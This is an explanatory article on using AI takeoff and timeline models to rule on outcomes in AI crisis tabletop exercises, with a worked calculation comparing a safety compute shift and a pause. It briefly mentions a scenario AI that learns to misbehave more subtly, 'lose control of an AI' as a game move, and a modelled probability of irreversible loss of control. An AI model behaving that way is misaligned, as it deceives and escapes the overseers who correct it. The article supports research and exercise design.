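# Using quantitative AI takeoff and timeline models to decide outcomes in tabletop exercises

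## What adjudication is and where a model of AI progress can enter a game

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Emergency planners and armed forces have long used such games, and research groups now run them on crises involving advanced AI. RAND, in *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts its own count in the hundreds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.)

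Suppose that in one of these games a team playing an AI company gets a worrying result from a safety test and moves half of its research compute to safety. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a company needs to train and run its models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute used for safety neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. The game clock then jumps ahead three months, and someone must say how capable the company's AI is now. Play can't go on without an answer, because the other teams need to know whether a rival has caught up, and the government team may be waiting to hear whether the AI can do something that would justify stepping in.

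A spreadsheet or simulation of AI progress could supply the answer, or a person could decide, with or without consulting the model first.

The move is large but not outlandish. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a fictional company raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9% after its AI has learned to misbehave more subtly. An author can write down what happens next, but in a game the consequences have to follow from what the players chose.

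### Adjudication, free and rigid

In wargaming, adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. The person or team that does it is called the umpire, though many exercises say facilitator or game master. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes adjudication as the end of a loop. Players study a situation, pick a future they want and act to bring it about, and the umpire then weighs their actions against everyone else's and presents a new situation. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* treats consequences as one of three things every wargame must have, along with human decisions and some friction that makes those decisions hard.

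The standard terms for adjudication come from military games. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) classifies adjudication methods mainly by how strictly rules constrain the umpire. In free adjudication, umpires decide results using their professional judgment and experience. In rigid adjudication, the result follows from rules, data and procedures the designers set beforehand, and a computer can handle it entirely. Semi-rigid adjudication, the usual mixed form, starts from the rigid result but lets the umpire modify or overrule it. The handbook also describes a consensual method, in which players and umpires reach a collective opinion. According to NATO, most wargames combine rules with expert judgment.

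A rigid rule can be very simple. Turnitsa gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds in some period, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting. The umpire scores 25 hits every time, without dice or debate. Other games use a combat results table. The umpire works out the ratio between the two forces, rolls a die and reads off who retreats and who takes losses. Such rules are fast if someone can supply their inputs quickly. Free adjudication can handle moves that the rules don't cover, but it takes the umpires a lot of time and leaves room for their opinions and biases. The mixed form is also slow, because the umpires still have to deliberate and now have to supply inputs to a system as well.

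Rigid rules still depend on judgment. The Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, a set of course notes from 2020, discusses the strength numbers that board wargames print on each brigade's counter, and observes that the need for good judgment has only moved from the umpire to the game's designer. The same is true of a spreadsheet of AI progress, because someone chose its parameters, the fixed numbers its results depend on, before the game began.

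*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, reserves "tabletop exercise" for a guided discussion of an emergency and "game" for an event with rules and, often, competing teams. AI exercises can be both, and their methods of adjudication vary as much as those of military exercises. *Intelligence Rising*, an AI exercise from the Cambridge research centre CSER, began as free role play in which an expert facilitator narrated the result of every action. Its designers later wrote rules for research, resources and resolving actions, partly so that it would take less expertise to run.

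### Why capability is harder to rule on than a battle

According to Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame*, an umpire in a free military game can draw on historical precedent, personal experience, reasoned debate and their own judgment. All four are readily available for a tank battle, since armies have fought many of them, officers who have served can help umpire, and analysts have been turning old battles into tables and equations for generations. In slides on adjudication, Mouat (2025) distinguishes battles, where relative odds and training matter most, from "unmeasurable" contests such as politics, morale and cyber operations, where human nature or missing data matters more.

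AI capability falls between those two groups. The inputs, such as the number of chips and the share used for research, are easy to count, but how much progress they produce is much less certain. There is a long record of AI progress, but people did the research for most of it, and a crisis game is usually about what happens once AI does the research. Adjudicators have no precedent to consult if, for example, a company hands its research over to its models and then halves their compute.

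Even the existing record is hard to interpret. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates range from a factor of about 1.1 a year to a factor of 300, so an umpire could find a precedent for almost any ruling.

Military gamers have met this problem with newer subjects. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argued that the common methods break down on novel problems with little experience or data to draw on, such as information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict. He thought part of the trouble was that designers mistake umpires, who are in fact dominant players, for impartial controllers. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly warns that a rules table based on industrial-age warfare would earn little confidence as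 a guide to a future digital war. Neither work is about AI, but both warnings carry over easily enough, and they give reason to doubt both the umpire's judgment and the rulebook.

The other difficulty is that each result changes how quickly the next one comes. Much of AI research is software engineering, so, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains, an AI that can do the engineering speeds up the research that produces its successors. Suppose two umpires are judging the same company at the same moment. One rules that help from AI makes its research three times as fast, and the other says four times. Over the next three-month turn, the company gets nine months' worth of research from the first umpire and twelve from the second. The extra research produces a better AI, which raises the speed again, so the gap between the two games grows beyond the umpires' original disagreement.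 Errors in judging a battle also carry forward, because casualties weaken a division in later turns, but the division can only lose the troops it has, whereas an error about research speed can keep growing as the AI improves.

How much AI progress a turn covers also depends heavily on when the turn falls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's paper on agreements to pause AI, presents an illustrative scenario, not an estimate, in which AI advances from the Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding work, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 for the first half of the progress and about 3 for the second. In a game that followed this scenario, a three-month turn at the end would cover about as much progress as all the earlier turns combined.

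Intuition can also go wrong on the safety move. Halving a company's research compute doesn't necessarily halve its progress, because research need not slow in proportion to compute and the company's total compute keeps growing. In Gan's case the total doubles every six months, so six months after halving the share used for research, the company has as much research compute as it had just before the move. It has still lost ground to a rival that never cut back, and people are bad at working out how much in their heads.

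### What the models estimate

Two kinds of model are relevant to the umpire's ruling. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach stated levels of ability. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once it does much of the research that improves it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as a timeline model only. It covers the time until AI can take over the coding or the research, but not the time from there to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both periods with one set of formulas, though one of its builders trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines. If a game opens before the Automated Coder, the point at which AI can take over the coding, the umpire needs a timeline model at the start and a takeoff model once AI is doing the research.

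Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its training compute and also finds methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. This is useful in a game because a move can change either factor. Buying chips raises training compute, and stealing a rival's research secrets raises algorithmic efficiency.

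However, players won't know what to do with six times the effective compute, so a model of AI progress needs some way to convert that number into an ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that effective compute determines an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes about half the time. An umpire can announce a time horizon to the players. But the conversion is questionable. The AI Futures Project notes in a 2026 update that effective compute makes sense only relative to some measure of ability, and that it looks "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines how capable an AI is.

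The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would without. The two umpires above disagreed about this number, with one putting it at three and the other at four. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* measures capability with a similar quantity, drawing each AI larger the more it could speed up research relative to the pace of 2025.

The progress multiplier is different from the speed-up in coding alone, which is usually larger because faster coding still leaves experiments limited by compute. Even the coding speed-up is disputed for AI that already exists. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times. An umpire whose game starts in the present day has to pick a starting value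 in that range, as does anyone who builds a model.

### Before, during and after play

Designers can run a model once before the game starts, using the parameters they find most plausible, and write the results into a fixed schedule in which, say, the Automated Coder arrives in month six and something stronger in month fourteen. Players' choices do not change the schedule. In the opening example, the schedule determines what AI the company has after three months, and the team's move to safety affects something else, perhaps how well the company understands its own system. FEMA allows for this kind of design when it notes that the consequences of players' actions in a game can be "either pre-scripted or decided dynamically".

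During play, the umpire can run a live model on the players' actual choices. For example, the umpire can enter the new research share, move the clock forward three months and read off the result. This works only if the model has an input for the move. In 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to simulate the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. For a move such as a theft or a merger, the umpire may first have to translate it into compute or efficiency, which requires judgment even if the rest of the procedure is rigid.

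Tables are the easier way to use a model during play. The designers run the model beforehand for, say, five levels of research compute and four starting levels of capability, and print the twenty results on a card. The umpire looks up the nearest result, much as in the naval gunfire example, so nobody has to run the model while players wait. The card has no entry for a move the designers didn't think of.

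Either tool will tend to pull the umpire towards its answer, even where the rules leave the umpire free to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence says that the spreadsheet "combat calculator" in military games is meant to inform the umpire's decision but influences it towards a rigid outcome, and that a full simulation does so more strongly.

After play, the designers can use a model to check the umpire's rulings. They enter the teams' choices and compare the model's path with the one the umpire announced. If the umpire had a company reach superintelligence in four months on a quarter of its compute, and no reasonable parameters reproduce that, anyone drawing lessons from the game should know. The comparison can also reveal a flaw in the model, which may omit something the umpire took into account. The check comes too late to change the players' experience, but it serves the other purpose of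 adjudication that the Australian Defence Force identifies, which is to support later analysis. It depends on good notes, and an entry such as "half our research compute, for now" may not be detailed enough. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises anyone who plans to feed players' decisions into a simulation afterwards to record them in enough detail for that use.

A single exercise could use a model at all three points. People disagree more sharply about the middle one, and about who makes the final decision there. Few organisers have published trials of a live takeoff model in an AI exercise, so much of the evidence comes from military, climate and business games.

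One view is that the model's result should be binding, so the umpire enters the players' choices and uses the capability level the model computes. Another is that the umpire should decide, by judgment or with the help of a fixed schedule, and that no model should recompute capability during the game. A middle view is that the model's result should be advisory, so the umpire sees it and can accept, modify or ignore it, as Turnitsa suggests for combat results.

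## How takeoff models turn compute and research choices into capability

An umpire who consults a takeoff model must first turn a team's move into numerical inputs. Those inputs depend on how the model represents AI research, and most models represent it in much the same way. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets out this approach in the Full Takeoff Model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Later models keep most of this approach, but each changes something that matters in a game.

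### The loop the models share

An AI company puts labour and compute into research. Researchers think of ideas and write code, and chips run the experiments that show which ideas work. If a company has many researchers and few chips, experiments wait for chips, so hiring more people helps less and less. Buying more chips also helps less and less when there are too few researchers to think of experiments worth running.

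Research raises software efficiency, which is how much AI a company gets out of each unit of computing. Better training algorithms, better data and better ways of prompting a finished model all raise it. Effective compute is software efficiency times training compute, and it determines what share of research tasks AI can do.

Automation then speeds up the research that produced it. If AI can do half of the tasks, staff can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 90% automation, each gets ten times as much, and at 99%, a hundred times. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do. METR's simplified model uses this rule, assuming that AI does its share so fast that people are always the bottleneck. The extra labour produces more research, which raises software efficiency again and leads to further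 automation.

The progress multiplier is smaller than the increase in labour, because the experiments still need chips. Ten times as much labour working in parallel only doubles the pace of software progress under the middle values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

Model builders differ on two of these conversions, the first being how much research a given amount of automation yields. METR's rule, at the cautious end, is that automating half the tasks doubles the labour. Davidson estimates that automating half the tasks multiplies output by two to eight times, depending on how far abundant AI work on those tasks can make up for scarce human work on the others. At 75% automation, his range is roughly 4 to 60 times.

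The other is how quickly *f* rises with effective compute. METR uses an S-shaped curve, so automation rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on one parameter. METR based its value for that parameter, like its others, on "basically educated guesses".

A team in a game can change labour, compute and perhaps how a company divides its compute. The builder fixes everything else in the loop.

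### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles out

Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The models express this with a law that economists first used for research in general. In Davidson and Houlden's version, leaving out constants that only set the units, it is:

$$g = a\,R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta} \qquad \text{with} \qquad R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

- *g* is the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning the proportion by which it rises in a month or a year.
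- *S* is the level of software efficiency, which starts at 1.
- *R* is the total research input.
- *L* is labour, whether people or AI do the work.
- *C* is the compute available for experiments.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute.
- λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. At 1, doubling the research input doubles the pace; at 0.6, it raises the pace by about half.
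- β is how fast improvements get harder to find. At 0.25, the same research input produces half the growth rate once software is 16 times as efficient.
- *a* is a constant that makes the formula match the pace of progress at the start.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in step with *S*. That pushes the growth rate up in proportion to *S* to the power λα. Meanwhile the search for improvements gets harder, which pulls the growth rate down in proportion to *S* to the power β. Whether progress speeds up depends only on which power is larger, so Davidson and Houlden work with their ratio:

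$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each doubling takes longer, so the burst of progress fades.

Their middle values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give *r* = 1.2. They started with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, raised it in steps to 4 to account for kinds of progress that the estimate missed, and then lowered it to 1.2, partly because of the lack of new chips. At 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, but their range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If λα stays at 0.3, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 14% less time at the top.

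These percentages compound quickly. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. Their middle guess is that full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. With *r* at 0.4, the tenth doubling would take about six months, slower than before AI took over the research. If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would become infinitely efficient after about 11 months.

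Since that can't happen, the builders add a ceiling on how efficient software can be. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. An *r* that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling, and from then on progress slows. How long an explosion lasts therefore depends on the guess about the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden describe as especially uncertain.

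AI can still improve after a fizzle in this sense, because a company can still buy chips. But no team can choose *r*, and whoever sets it largely decides whether a company that reaches full automation a little before its rivals will widen its lead in capability.

### Models of the whole economy

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. At each step of simulated time, the model multiplies software efficiency by the computing a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the world's largest training run. The result is that run's effective compute, which a curve converts into the share of tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36, counted as if the run used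 the algorithms of 2020. The model then calculates how much software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending grow before the next step.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model as three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. All three use capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation, and their outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available at the next step. The size of the workforce follows a path set outside the simulation.

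Davidson also sets investment by rule. He assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the human labour in software research grows by 25% a year instead of about 20%, and the people and equipment in hardware research by 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's AI computing that goes into the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. These rules are sensible in a forecast, which has no players, but in a game the company teams are there to decide how much to spend on the next training run.

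An umpire can partly replace the rules with the teams' choices. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where anyone can enter parameters and see the resulting paths. But a growth rate that applies from wake-up onwards is a poor fit for a pause that begins in month six and ends in month nine. The umpire would have to stop the simulation, change the rates and restart it from the levels it had reached, then do the same when the pause ended.

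The results also need to be translated into specific AI abilities, because they cover things like the share of tasks that AI can automate, the size of the economy and the state of hardware and software. Davidson says the framework can't directly predict whether an AI understands its own situation or is better than any human at persuasion, which may be what a government team in a crisis most wants to know.

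Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the world economy, but in it spending drives AI progress. AI takes over tasks in the economy, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE uses the same law of diminishing returns, with research spending in place of labour and compute. It has no separate step in which AI takes over the research itself, so an umpire can't use it to decide what happens when a company hands its research to its AI models.

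*GATE* is more useful for moves that involve chips, because it represents them in more detail than the other models:

- Better software improves every chip a company already owns, while better hardware improves only the chips it buys from then on. A stolen algorithm could help at once. A stolen chip design would not.
- Chips lose about 30% of their value to the company each year through failure and obsolescence. A team that stops buying has about 7% less compute after a three-month turn.
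- The cost of expanding rises more than with the square of the speed, so a crash programme gets far less per dollar than a gradual one.
- Running a model for longer can partly replace training a better one. In the paper's own example, a hundred times as much computing at the time of use is worth ten times as much training. The trade works only within limits, and the company pays again each time it uses the model.

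Training also accumulates, so if a company puts no compute into training for a turn, the size of its largest run stays the same, as an umpire would expect.

The trouble with *GATE* is that it already contains a decision-maker. An imaginary "social planner" divides the world's income between consumption, chips, research and other investment, and divides compute between training AI and running it, to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. If the umpire limits training runs, the planner reallocates everything else optimally, and in the standard version it does so with full knowledge of what is coming. No team would respond that way, and *GATE* lists the absence of competing firms and strategic behaviour among its limitations.

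Epoch AI's model is more useful to a government team than to a company team because users can cap large training runs, tax hardware purchases, and subsidise or tax AI research. Users need to check the results, since Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that they become unreliable for some settings. It suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.

### Models of AI research alone

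Most AI crisis games cover a few companies over months rather than the world economy over decades. Davidson and Houlden's model is closer to the scale of these games, but it starts only when AI can do all of a company's research. They define this as when the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour.

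The user sets four numbers: the initial speed-up, the value of *r*, the distance to the ceiling, and how strongly additional parallel labour raises the pace. The calculation fits in a small spreadsheet. Each row doubles software efficiency, adds the doubling time to the clock, calculates the next doubling time and lowers *r* a little. With the middle values, about nine doublings fit into a three-month turn. At the recent rate, they would have taken 27 months. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so the company's AI has advanced by a bit more than a year of normal progress. Players can understand that even if they don't know what nine doublings of software efficiency means.

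However, teams don't decide any of the four numbers. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and assume no pauses for safety work, legal review or giving people time to understand what is going on. These assumptions rule out the two moves a company team seems most likely to make in a crisis, changing its compute and pausing.

If a company moves half of its research compute to safety, an umpire might halve *C* in the formula. Under the law given above, this slows software progress by 19%. But Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up with a shorter version of the law, in which λ applies only to labour. Under that version, the same cut slows progress by 29%. The discrepancy doesn't matter in the paper, where compute never changes, but it changes the company team's result.

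Research elasticity is the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by 1%. It is 0.3 in the main law and 0.5 in the shorter one. METR's ranges imply a value between about 0.5 and 0.9, so halving compute would directly slow research by 30% to 46%. The builder's choice of elasticity can therefore more than double the slowdown caused by a safety move, and a designer who wants players to take the trade-off between safety and speed seriously should tell them which value the game uses.

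METR's model forecasts only timelines, but it is the easiest of these to update with players' decisions. It simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 and takes monthly schedules of human labour and compute as inputs. By default, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, but an umpire could change any month of either schedule.

It also uses the same *C* for experiments and, multiplied by software efficiency, for the effective compute of the company's best AI. This is awkward in a game, because an umpire who halves *C* immediately makes the company's existing AI worse. A real company that gives up half its chips can still run the model it trained last year, just in fewer copies. The umpire therefore has to keep the old training figure for the existing AI and apply the cut only to experiments and the next training run.

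The AI Futures Model divides a company's compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company runs. The model calculates research progress by multiplying that number by research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Research taste is the model's main addition to the loop. The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher and about 4 to a researcher in roughly the top one in a thousand. AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's taste is the average across the remaining human researchers and the AIs that replaced the others. This average barely changes while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then rises steadily once AI is better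 than all of them.

This gives the model three stages, although the formulas stay the same throughout:

1. AI takes over the coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, and its length depends on how much effective compute that milestone requires. The builders originally set the requirement from the trend in time horizons. Since a 2026 update they have also used measured speed-ups in coding and the revenue of the leading AI company.
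2. AI takes over research taste. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researchers and makes the rest of the research staff unnecessary. It goes faster if AI already has good taste when it finishes taking over the coding.
3. AI improves itself up to superintelligence and beyond. Faster coding adds little by now, because the experiments are waiting for chips, so further acceleration has to come mostly from taste or from more compute.

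The last stage has a test like the one for *r*. If each doubling of effective compute doubles taste *m* times, progress can speed up through taste alone when *m* is greater than β. With one builder's middle values, *m* is less than β, and each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, however, the builders let the company's compute keep growing, so progress can continue quickly even when this test fails.

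The same move can be worth very different amounts to a team at different stages. Suppose a team poaches ten of a rival's best researchers. During the coding stage, this raises the company's average research taste and could be one of the better moves available. Once AI surpasses every human researcher, the new hires add nothing. An umpire who gives the team the same bonus in both cases is no longer following the model.

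In an exercise, a team could control its company's compute, its human staff and how the compute is split between training, experiments and AI coders. The models' builders fix that split, as well as how research taste grows, how hard improvements are to find and how labour and compute combine. The published forecasts assume that everyone goes as fast as the technology allows, so modelling a pause means cutting the compute and labour schedules.

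The simulated training run that the builders added in 2026 helps represent pauses, because a better algorithm now does little for an AI until the company has trained a model with it. A team that stops training but continues research would presumably accumulate better methods and advance quickly when it resumed training. The earlier version couldn't show this because it applied each improvement immediately.

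Designers who use the model should record which version they ran and whose parameters they chose. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the model's builders moved their median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. In a game that opens in 2027, a shift of that size can determine whether the milestone arrives during play.

### More than one company

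None of these models simulates several AI companies making separate decisions. The simplest workaround is to run a one-company model once for each team. The umpire then has to account for how the teams affect one another, for example through published research, staff who change employers and competition for the same chips.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026, RAND) models rivalry directly, with two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. Better AI leads to wider deployment, from which the leader learns how to improve its AI and earns money for more hardware. Technology also spreads to the follower, which counteracts the leader's advantage. Depending on the parameters, the gaps either close or keep widening until the follower can't catch up.

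Sytsma also tests interventions by the follower at different times and finds that they work much better while the gap is small. If the leader is pulling away because its AI improves itself, a late response generally achieves little, whereas a lead that comes from deployment and reinvestment is easier to delay or prevent. These results could help an umpire rule on a crash programme by the team that is behind.

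But an umpire can't work out what the leader's AI can do from the gap alone. The umpire could take the leader's level from a takeoff model and subtract the gap, but the two models measure capability differently, so the umpire would have to make another judgment about how to convert between them. Sytsma also assumes that the AI works reliably, and leaves out misuse, alignment failure and loss of control, one of which is the crisis in many AI exercises.

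### From a player's move to an input

The table lists moves that teams in an AI exercise might make and the number the umpire would change for each. Not every model has every input, and none of the five timeline and takeoff models described above has an input for the moves in the last four rows.

| Move | Input to change | What the umpire still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or build more chips | Compute, from the date the chips arrive | Delivery time and the price of hurrying |
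| Move research compute to safety | Experiment compute, and training compute if it shares the cut | Whether the safety work also produces better methods |
| Take chips from customers and use them for training | The split of compute | Lost income and angry customers |
| Let the existing AI think for longer | Compute for running AI | Which tasks benefit |
| Hire or lose researchers | Human labour, or research taste for exceptional people | How good they are, and whether AI has already surpassed them |
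| Pause all research | Labour and experiment compute, both at zero | Cheating, and whether the company keeps buying chips |
| Pause large training runs only | Training compute, held at its present level | How much research goes on in the meantime |
| Merge two companies | Compute and staff, added together | How much of their software overlaps |
| Steal a rival's research methods | Software efficiency, raised once | How much of the material the thief can use |
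| Cap training runs or tax chips | A limit on training compute, or a higher price for chips | Compliance |
| Corrupt a rival's data or experiments | None | Everything |
| Steal the weights of a rival's AI | None | Everything |
| Pass a law on liability or on reporting test results | None | Everything |
| Lose control of an AI | None | Everything |

The table includes only the subtler kind of sabotage. If a team blows up a data centre, the umpire can remove the chips. But if it tampers with a rival's experiments to mislead the rival's researchers, the umpire has nothing in the formulas to change, because research in them can only raise software efficiency or leave it unchanged. The umpire could cancel a month or two of the victim's research, but would have to guess how many months to cancel and when the victim finds out.

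Stealing weights causes a deeper problem. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the AI without having trained it. In the loop, an AI's ability always comes from its owner's training compute and software efficiency, but a thief gets the ability without the compute or efficiency that produced it. If the umpire raises the thief's software efficiency to match the stolen AI, the thief's next training run will be as efficient as the victim's, as though it had stolen the methods too. If the umpire raises its training compute instead, the thief appears to have carried out a huge training run that it lacked the resources for. Either mistake carries over into later turns.

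A better fix is to leave both numbers alone and set the share of research tasks that the thief's AI can do to the victim's level until the thief trains a better AI itself. The umpire would have to work out separately whether the thief has the chips it needs to run the stolen AI at a useful scale.

A new law affects capability only through how companies respond to it. A cap on training runs is easy to enter into a model because it limits a quantity the model already contains. A law that makes companies liable for harm from their AI is harder to enter, because one company might delay a release, another might move its research abroad and another might carry on as before. The company teams are in the room, so the umpire can ask how they respond and enter any resulting change in compute or staff.

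## One game turn computed by hand

Most takeoff models need a computer, but the one in Gan's paper on agreements to pause AI can be worked through with a pocket calculator. Gan built it to study rules for slowing down a single AI company and then reused it to study treaties, so using it here to adjudicate a game is only an illustration. Its numbers are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The most important, an 18-month takeoff at full speed, comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group offered the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

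Suppose a company's AI became an Automated Coder twelve months ago. A safety test has now gone badly, and the team playing the company is deciding whether to move half of its research compute to safety or pause capability research for six months. The umpire has to work out how far each option would set back the company's capability research.

### The model

Time *t* is in months, and month 0 is the arrival of the Automated Coder. The company's compute, *K*, starts at 1 and doubles every six months:

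$$K(t) = 2^{t/6}$$

The company divides that compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

$$x + s + i = 1$$

At full speed, the shares are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 for the Automated Coder to 1 for an AI that is better than top human experts in every field. It rises at this rate:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta \cdot 10^{F} \cdot (xK)^{0.5}$$

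The term 10^*F* represents AI speeding up AI research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at *F* = 1 as at *F* = 0. The exponent 0.5 is the research elasticity, so a company needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Gan set the constant θ to 0.017463 so that an undisturbed takeoff lasts 18 months.

If the research share stays constant from month 0, the umpire can solve this without a simulation. The square root of *K* is 2^(*t*/12). Dividing both sides by 10^*F* puts capability on the left and time on the right:

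$$10^{-F}\,dF = \theta\sqrt{x}\;2^{t/12}\,dt$$

Integrating both sides from month 0 gives:

$$\frac{1 - 10^{-F}}{\ln 10} = \theta\sqrt{x}\,\left(2^{t/12} - 1\right)\frac{12}{\ln 2}$$

With *x* at 0.50, *F* is about 0.29 at month 12 and reaches 1 at month 18. Gan also links to an interactive page that runs the paper's model in a browser.

The umpire can use the bracket on the right to measure research. At full speed, it equals 1 at month 12 and 1.83 at month 18. If one unit is the research that the company does in its first twelve months, the whole takeoff needs 1.83 units, and 0.83 remain when the team makes its move. The umpire only has to calculate when the company finishes those 0.83 units.

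### The two moves

Halving the research share multiplies the pace by the square root of a half, or 0.71. The last 0.83 units therefore take as long as 0.83 / 0.71 = 1.17 units would have taken at the full share. 2^(*t*/12) equals 2 at month 12, so it has to rise by 1.17 to 3.17. It reaches that value at about month 20.0, two months later than at the full share.

If the company pauses instead, it does no capability research until month 18, when 2^(*t*/12) has risen to 2.83. It then needs that value to rise by another 0.83, to 3.66, which happens at about month 22.4. Players who gave up six months may well dispute a delay of only 4.4. The delay is shorter than the pause because compute kept growing, so the company resumes research 41% faster than when it stopped and does six months' work in 4.4 months.

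The earlier the company pauses, the more of the lost time it recovers. A six-month pause at month 0 would delay the end of the takeoff by only 2.4 months, because the extra compute would speed up all of the research. The same pause just before the end would delay it by nearly six months, because almost no research would be left to speed up.

If turns last three months, however, the umpire can't wait until month 20 and has to announce a result for month 15. By then the company would be at 0.49 at full speed, 0.42 with half the research share, and still at 0.29 if it paused. At full speed it would have reached 0.42 at about month 14.2, so the move to safety has delayed the team by about three and a half weeks so far.

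A pause also lets rivals catch up. Gan's paper includes a follower country that starts six months behind. It does its own research and also closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by picking up the leader's methods, a rate Gan derived from assumptions about the size of the lead. Calculating the follower's progress requires a spreadsheet. If the follower keeps going while the leader pauses, it rises from 0.11 at month 12 to 0.22 at month 18, against the leader's 0.29. The leader is still ahead but has lost well over half of its lead.

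Gan's model also gives a probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI, which an umpire could use to decide the outcome with dice. The risk rises with the capability of the AI in use and with how fast that capability grows, and accumulated safety research reduces it. Gan scaled the risk to match another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, a 75% chance over a full-speed takeoff, and treats that figure as the top of a range. With this scaling, the risk for the turn from month 12 to month 15 is about one in six at full speed, or about one in 25 if the company pauses and gives its research compute to safety.

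### What the umpire decided before the sum

These results depend on how the umpire turned the team's words into numbers. The umpire entered "We're moving half our research compute to safety" as a research share of 0.25 from month 12 until the end of the takeoff, but the team didn't say how long the move would last. If the team restores the old share after one three-month turn, the takeoff ends at month 18.7 instead of 20.0.

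Safety research may also advance capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell them apart. An umpire with ten minutes between turns would find it even harder. In the group's example, a company spends a quarter of its compute on safety research and publishes the results, which advances capability as much as spending another 5% of its compute on capability research would. A fifth of the safety compute therefore also counts as capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a version of the progress formula with the same fraction. With that version, the team's move ends the takeoff at month 19.4, so the delay shrinks from 2.0 months to 1.4.

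The delay could disappear if the team worded its move slightly differently. Suppose it says, "We're putting another quarter of our chips into safety." This may be the same move, since half of the research compute is a quarter of all the compute, but the chips could also come from those serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. If the chips come from customers, capability research keeps its share and every capability arrives on schedule, so the takeoff still ends at month 18, but the company provides less service to its customers. The umpire should ask the team which source it means, because the team may not have thought about it.

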